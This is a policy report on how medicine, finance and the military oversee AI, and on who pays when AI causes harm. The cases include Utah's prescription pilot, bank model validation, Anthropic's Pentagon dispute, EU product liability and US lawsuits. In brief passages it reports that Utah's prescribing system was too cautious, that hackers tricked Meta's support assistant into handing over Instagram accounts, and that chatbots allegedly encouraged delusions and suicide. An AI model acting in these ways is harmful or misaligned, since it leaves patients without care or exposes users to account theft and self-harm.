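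When an AI and a doctor disagree, the AI is not always wrong. In the first five months of its pilot, Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by the State of Utah to its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another, and that the system was generally too cautious. The sample was small and the company supplied the data, so Utah has begun an independent evaluation. Following up patients to see whether they improved would provide better evidence than measuring agreement.

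### Who can stop a pilot?

Utah's medical board cannot stop the state's pilots, although its doctors know the most about the potential harm. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), replying that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

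The state's AI office can end any agreement at any time, for any reason. A company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to approving every prescription in advance. These are strong powers, but the office aims to foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it has to judge a programme that it also wants to succeed. The medical board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals, which is an improvement, though it still has no veto.

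Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, thinks most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot are low-risk. But she warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that one approved use of AI quickly leads to others. Within a year, Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it issue new ones, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

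One of its longer-term ideas is to license an AI system much as it licenses a doctor. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could discipline it afterwards. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts have called for standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. But the person who passes a doctor's licensing examination is the one who treats patients, whereas an AI system's underlying model can change after the system is licensed. The licence would therefore need to cover a particular version and lapse when the model changed.

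### How banks check their models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to predict who will repay a loan, detect fraud and decide how much capital to hold. Model risk is the danger that a model is wrong, or that someone uses it for a purpose it doesn't suit. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two American bank regulators, published guidance on managing this risk, and many banks built their procedures around it.

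A bank first lists its models and records what each is for, who is responsible for it and how much damage it could do. Otherwise, a small model in one department's spreadsheet can affect thousands of loans without senior managers knowing it exists.

Then people who did not build the model validate it. They question its assumptions, check its data and test it on past loans. They need enough authority to make the builders change it. The bank also monitors the model while using it. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would fail to repay and 320 did, the bank would investigate and might restrict the model until it found the cause.

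In April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version keeps the main practices but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. An American bank therefore has to decide how thoroughly to check a language model under its general risk-management duties. This gives it room to experiment, but it has less specific guidance for these models than for more familiar ones.

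Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a broader set of principles. *Model risk management principles for banks*, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a weak model. The principles also apply to AI models, and the authority expects a bank to make sure that a supplier's model meets the standards the bank applies to its own.

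### What a bank cannot check in a rented model

That expectation is hard to meet when the bank rents a language model from a company that keeps the weights and most of the training data to itself.

| Check | Credit model built by the bank | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Staff can inspect every record | The developer may provide only a summary |
| Reasoning | Staff can measure how much each factor affects the result | The model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer |
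| Test on past cases | The bank can exclude cases used in training | The model may have read about the outcome |
| Changes | The bank decides when to update | The developer may update or retire the model |
| Results in use | The bank can compare predictions with outcomes | The bank can do the same |

Testing a model on past cases can mislead even a careful bank. Suppose the bank tests it on companies that applied for loans in 2022. If the training data included news reports from 2024, it may have contained the names of those that went bankrupt, and the test would then overstate how well the model predicts failure. The bank would need to use cases that ended after the model was trained, but there may be too few of them for a reliable result.

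A bank should be cautious about using a model for tasks whose results take years to appear, because a model is easiest to check by its results in use. Staff can soon find out whether it summarises documents correctly by comparing a sample with the originals, but the bank may not know whether it judges 20-year mortgages well until long after lending the money. American lenders must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and a bank that does not know how the model reached its answer cannot be sure that the reasons it gives are true.

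No single bank can see the effect of many banks renting the same model. If the model overlooks the same warning sign at 30 banks, each may treat its loss as an isolated mistake. Britain has a partial remedy. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators set rules for the services it provides to banks and other financial firms. Regulators could use this power to examine a model developer directly, but only in its role as a supplier to those firms.

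### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

No outside regulator approves a military's weapons. The Pentagon, for example, sets the rules for its own autonomous weapons, judges the evidence and uses the weapons. Its 2023 directive on these weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, required realistic testing. Senior officials also had to review many of them before development and again before use. The directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not ban autonomous weapons.

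Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and after talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from defence work, usually to keep out products that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage.

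Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

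The California court focused on why the government had punished Anthropic, while the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Although the rulings conflict, the California ruling does not cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

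The majority's reasoning matters well beyond this case. A supplier's control over a hosted model is a safety advantage for most customers, but a general may see it as a danger because the supplier could change or withdraw the model during an operation. The seriousness of this risk depends on where the model runs. If the military keeps a fixed copy on its own computers, the supplier cannot alter it remotely.

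### Should a supplier limit a government's use?

A company normally chooses what it sells and on what terms. Anthropic's restrictions resembled the usage policies that model developers impose on other customers, and the Pentagon was free to buy another model. Anthropic also knows how its models fail. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI could aid surveillance by assembling scattered records, including data the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Existing law permits much of this because nobody could do it cheaply when legislators wrote the rules.

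The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier can interpret its own restrictions during a war, it may decide whether an operation goes ahead. This problem gets worse if the suppliers of the chips, computers and model all set different limits. The military also says that further promises to a company are unnecessary because it already has to obey laws on surveillance and armed conflict.

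This argument is a stronger reason for choosing another supplier than for designating the company a security risk. The Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought a model without restrictions. Excluding a company from defence work because it asked for conditions also discourages other suppliers from raising concerns, even when they know a product is unreliable. The government needs a separate reason for the designation, and the appeals court accepted one that could apply to almost any supplier that can update its own software.

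A contract could address part of each side's concern. It could forbid specific uses in words that both sides understand in advance, give the military a fixed version of the model, and let a court or arbitrator settle disagreements, so that the supplier could not decide on its own to switch the model off. Congress could also pass laws limiting autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These would bind every supplier and administration, whereas Anthropic's terms cover only Claude.

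### Who approves, and on what evidence

| | Medicine | Finance | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a use | The FDA for many devices; in Utah's pilots, the AI office and the licensing division | Usually the bank; regulators must approve the models it uses to calculate capital | The military's own senior officials |
| What evidence they ask for | Tests of safety and effectiveness; in Utah, agreement with doctors | Independent validation and a comparison of predictions with results | Realistic tests, which are often secret |
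| Who can stop it | The FDA, the state or the hospital | The bank or its supervisor | Commanders and political leaders; Congress or a court in some cases |

Only in medicine, of the three fields, does an outsider commonly examine a product before anyone uses it. Bank supervisors mostly check whether a bank has properly checked its own models, which suits a sector with thousands of models and plenty of data on their results. The military has the weakest outside control, although its mistakes can kill people who have no way to complain.

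Nobody in the three sectors has to approve the underlying model. If each regulator had that power, several would examine the same model, and most of them lack the staff. They could more easily report suspected model faults to a technical body such as the Commerce Department's CAISI, which already tests models. CAISI could then check whether, for example, a wrong drug dose and a wrong loan amount came from the same fault, such as dropping a digit, and warn everyone else who uses that version of the model.

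## Assigning liability after harm

Suppose the woman injured by the wrong antibiotic dose sues. Each of the four organisations in the medical example can blame the other three, which is the problem of many hands, but a court still has to decide who pays and how much.

### From the injury to the judgment

A court first identifies the harm, because this determines which laws apply. The woman has lost part of her kidney function and six months' earnings, and almost every legal system lets people claim for bodily injury. A nurse whom the ranking program rejected would normally rely on discrimination law instead. A regulator looks for a broken duty and can begin without an injured person. It can order changes or impose a fine, but the fine usually goes to the state, not to the patient.

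Next, the court works out which part failed. The assistant's log should show whether it received the woman's kidney results. If it did, an expert can run her record through the same version of the model many times, since its answers may vary. Suppose the model overlooks the kidney results in 30 of 1,000 runs on her full 200-page record, but in none of 1,000 runs on a two-page summary. The fault then probably lies in how the model handles long records.

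The court then asks who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. They conclude that a company cannot use its AI agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is part of the risk it accepted. Reed and colleagues cite a more lenient view from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks people cannot foresee many AI errors unless they can see how the system works.

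The stricter view seems right for the start-up and the hospital, which have little excuse for not expecting wrong doses. Selbst's point is more convincing for the doctor, who may know that the assistant makes mistakes but not be able to tell which suggestions are wrong.

Finally, the court applies one or more bodies of law.

| Law | What the claimant must prove | Possible claim in the medical example |
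|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party broke a promise | The hospital sues the start-up because the assistant is less accurate than the contract promised |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, and its carelessness caused the harm | The patient sues the hospital for dropping the pharmacist's check |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The patient sues the start-up, and also the model developer if the model was defective |

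Product liability is often strict, so the maker pays for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. The injured person still has to show that a defect existed. American courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was reasonably available, which makes claims about design resemble negligence claims.

A deployer cannot avoid liability by blaming its software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

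### Working out who was involved

An injured person may not know which organisations to sue. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and used language models to identify the organisations behind each one, mainly to find out whether companies had warned investors about the risks. They could check this for 1,901 incidents, all involving companies registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator.

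The coders looked for the deployer and the provider, two roles taken from the EU AI Act, and for an upstream provider, meaning the company that supplied the part that failed, such as a general-purpose model. For each role, they recorded whether the reports named an organisation, described one without naming it or left it unknown.

The roles are not always obvious. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. One database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, but Allmendinger and colleagues coded Meta as both deployer and provider. In another case, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital. The researchers coded Amazon as the deployer, but the reports did not identify the robot's maker.

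Of the 3,828 reported incidents in which people misused AI, 1,706 (45%) had no named provider or deployer. The 1,901 incidents include only those that coders had already linked to a registered company, so they cannot show how often companies are identifiable in general.

When two language models coded the same incidents, they agreed more about providers than about deployers. Their agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be because news reports usually name a well-known product but are less clear about who was using it.

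Counting upstream providers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. This is weak evidence that underlying models are rarely at fault, because reporters seldom know which model a product runs on. The count also left out companies not registered with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Having one of these roles does not make an organisation blameworthy. For example, the study coded Stanford researchers as deployers when they tested five companies' speech recognition and found more errors with Black speakers. A court would therefore need its own evidence about what each organisation did, which is hard to get from outside. Companies told investors about fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

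A company's earlier warnings to investors can help prove that it foresaw a risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had only provided the system, and in 24% of those where they had only deployed it. A missing warning proves little, because American companies have to disclose only the risks that matter to investors.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

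Once a court knows who was involved, it needs a reason to make one of them pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. It can do this by placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

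The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 hospitals use the medical assistant and it causes 20 serious injuries a year. If each injury costs €200,000 in care, lost earnings and suffering, the expected harm is €4 million a year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0 | €4.0 million | €4.0 million |
| The model developer retrains the model to read long records better | €3.0 million | 10 | €2.0 million | €5.0 million |
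| The start-up adds software that checks doses against kidney results | €0.3 million | 16 | €0.8 million | €1.1 million |
| The hospitals have pharmacists check every dose | €4.0 million | 18 | €0.4 million | €4.4 million |

The start-up is the cheapest avoider, although pharmacists would prevent more injuries. If the start-up has to pay for every injury, it will spend €0.3 million on a check to save €3.2 million. If the hospitals had to pay instead, they would rather compensate patients than spend €4 million on pharmacists to avoid €3.6 million in claims. They could each pay the start-up only €3,000 to add its check, but 100 hospitals would have to agree and each would prefer the others to pay.

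The calculation also depends on whose injuries it includes. If the same fault affects other products built on the model, retraining might prevent another €5 million of harm from those products. Retraining would then be worth €3 million whatever the start-up did.

American courts sometimes define negligence in similar terms, following a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under his test, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The start-up would therefore be negligent if it left out its check. If it added the check, the four patients still injured each year would have no claim against it under a negligence rule, while under strict liability it would have to pay them €0.8 million.

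But strict liability for the start-up alone could leave cheap precautions unused. Suppose pharmacists could prevent two of the remaining four injuries by checking only the one patient in twenty who has kidney disease. This would cost €200,000 and save €400,000, but the hospitals would have no financial incentive to do it if the start-up paid every claim. Holding the hospitals liable for negligence as well would create that incentive.

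### When that party lacks information or money

Now suppose the model developer knows that its model loses numbers in long records but has told nobody. The start-up tested only short records and expects one injury a year instead of 20. It calculates that its check would cost €300,000 and prevent only €160,000 of harm, so it leaves the check out, even though it will have to pay for every injury.

The cheapest first step is now for the developer to disclose its error rates. If this costs €20,000 and persuades the start-up to add its check, the total cost is €1.12 million, almost as low as before. The developer should therefore bear the loss if it concealed the fault, and the start-up should bear it if it ignored a clear warning. If neither knew of the fault, it is better to place the loss on whichever could have discovered it more cheaply. That may be the start-up, which could have repeated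 its tests on long records.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made a similar adjustment in 1972, proposing to place liability on whoever can best compare the costs and act on the comparison. In AI, there may be no such party, so Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The regulated firm that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible.

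A different problem arises when the start-up understands the danger but could not pay for the harm. Suppose it has only €2 million. Each year there is still a 5% chance that a faulty update will give wrong doses at every hospital and cause €80 million of harm, so the expected harm is still €4 million a year. The check would reduce the chance to 1% and prevent an average of €3.2 million of harm to patients a year. But the start-up cannot lose more than its €2 million, so the check saves it only 4% of that, or €80,000, which gives it no financial reason to spend €300,000 on the check.

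Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge the start-up much more if it skipped the check. The law could also make the model developer liable for any damages the start-up cannot pay. The developer could then require the check as a condition of access, at little cost to itself, but it might refuse small medical customers altogether instead.

The parties can also move the loss by contract, using an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse another party for claims made against that party. If the start-up has indemnified the developer and a patient wins €200,000 from the developer, the start-up must reimburse it. This works well if the start-up was the cheapest avoider, but a large developer may be able to demand an indemnity even for its own mistakes. The firm giving the indemnity may also be unable to pay the full claim. This start-up could cover at most €2 million of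 an €80 million claim.

### The EU's revised product liability law

The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024), which member states have to write into their own laws, replaces rules from 1985. It defines software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, which settles a long-standing doubt. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

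The start-up's assistant is therefore a product, but the university group's paper is not, because the directive excludes information. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If courts treat freely published weights as such software, a start-up that built its assistant on a university's free model would be liable for the model's defects, and the university would not.

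A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the model developer could not rely on its general statement that the model sometimes misreads numbers. The maker also remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce and for harmful behaviour that the product learns after sale.

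A model built into a product would probably count as a component. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the patient could claim the whole amount from either the start-up or the model developer, and whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or the start-up's instructions, for example if the start-up sent records to the model that were far longer than its documentation allowed.

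Neither company could reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the hospital had dropped its pharmacist's check. The patient would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law, because a hospital is not normally a manufacturer. If the model developer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

The directive forbids contracts that limit a patient's rights, but it does let a product's maker agree not to recover money from a small software supplier. In the medical example, the supplier is the large company, so this protection would not help the start-up.

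### Getting evidence and proving the defect

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible claim, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

In some situations the court must also presume part of her case, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

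| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
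| Proof is excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption is especially useful in AI cases, because the patient does not have to explain how the system works. She might show that the assistant repeatedly ignores kidney results in long records, and the start-up would then have to prove that something else caused her injury.

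These rules reduce the advantage a company gains by keeping information to itself, but they apply only to evidence the defendant holds. If the patient sues only the start-up, national law determines whether she can obtain the model developer's test results. She may need to sue both companies to see those results.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the rejected nurse could not claim under it. In most countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That will be hard to prove if an ordinary test on long records would have exposed the fault.

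### Which countries are ready?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December. The original text gave 9 December as the cut-off, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU has corrected the date. An assistant already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later change, such as an update or the system's own continued learning, is substantial enough to make it legally a new product.

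In January, Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) described progress on implementing the directive as fragmented. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts and seven had taken early steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

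Some of the others have probably finished since. Germany's bill was already in parliament, and on 1 December Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI from 9 December.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as possible, but they may be unable to read a law written for physical goods as covering hosted software.

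The laws will also differ slightly, even though the directive is meant to prevent this. Finland's law will not let manufacturers argue that the defect was undiscoverable, which the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

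American law on AI liability is developing case by case. Many of the important decisions so far concern whether a claim can go ahead. At that stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so a ruling for the claimant does not establish that the defendant did anything wrong.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful relationship. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped develop the service and supplied technology for it. Google said that it had not designed or managed the app.

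In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

The judge let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. A component's maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Under the second rule, a company that only sells access to a sound general-purpose model faces much less risk of liability than one whose engineers help build the application.

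In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not publish. As a result, no court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible for it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

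Employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer. But in July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley proceed with his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, that is, on their behalf. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software the task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The judge rejected his other argument, that Workday was an employment agency.

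In May 2025, the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

Whether a software firm counts as an employer's agent depends on how much of the decision the employer hands over. A firm whose software rejects applicants may be an agent, but a firm does not become one by selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort them. The supplier of the hospital's ranking program would therefore take on more legal risk if it advertised the program as a replacement for human screening.

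### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue to enforce state law without proving how a product injured a particular person. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

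OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It both trains the models and runs ChatGPT, so it cannot argue, as Google did over Character.AI, that another company designed the application.

Blycha and colleagues report that California's suit, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and of making misleading statements about safety. The suit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the hack of Hugging Face. The allegations have not been proven in court. If California wins, a developer could be liable for what a model does during testing, before any customer has access to it.

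### When the defendant cannot pay

Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its platform. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needs court approval.

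When an American company enters bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop, and people with claims have to wait for a share of its assets. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first. Suppose a company has $32 million in assets and owes $200 million to injured users and other unsecured creditors. If secured lenders and bankruptcy costs take $12 million, the remaining $20 million would pay those creditors ten cents for every dollar owed, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000.

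A buyer can often acquire a bankrupt company's business free of most old claims. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that its service will keep running. The business may therefore continue under a new owner, while people the old company harmed share what is left of its assets.

Raising money for creditors can also conflict with protecting users. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

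A company's bankruptcy does not normally stop claims against other companies, so an injured user may still be able to sue a solvent supplier. The ruling on Google therefore matters to future claimants, but they would have to show that the supplier's component was defective or that the supplier had taken a substantial part in building the product. The EU's directive holds the maker of a defective component jointly liable with the product's maker, which gives a patient a better chance of finding someone who can pay.

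If every liable company is insolvent, the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money. A levy on AI companies could pay for such a scheme. Companies with worse safety records should pay more, since a flat levy would give them no reason to improve.
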